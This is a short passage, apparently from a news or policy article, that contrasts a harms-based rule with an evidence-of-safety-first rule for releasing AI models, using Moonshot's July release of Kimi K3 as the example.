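The two sides also disagree about what to do when the evidence is incomplete, as it usually is. The letter's signatories want protections that respond to "real and demonstrated harms", so a developer may publish until someone shows that a model has done damage. Özcan and colleagues want credible evidence of safety before release. Moonshot had no reason to hold back Kimi K3 in July under the signatories' rule, but under the tiered rule it would have had to wait until somebody showed that defenders could cope with the attacks the two institutes had just seen.
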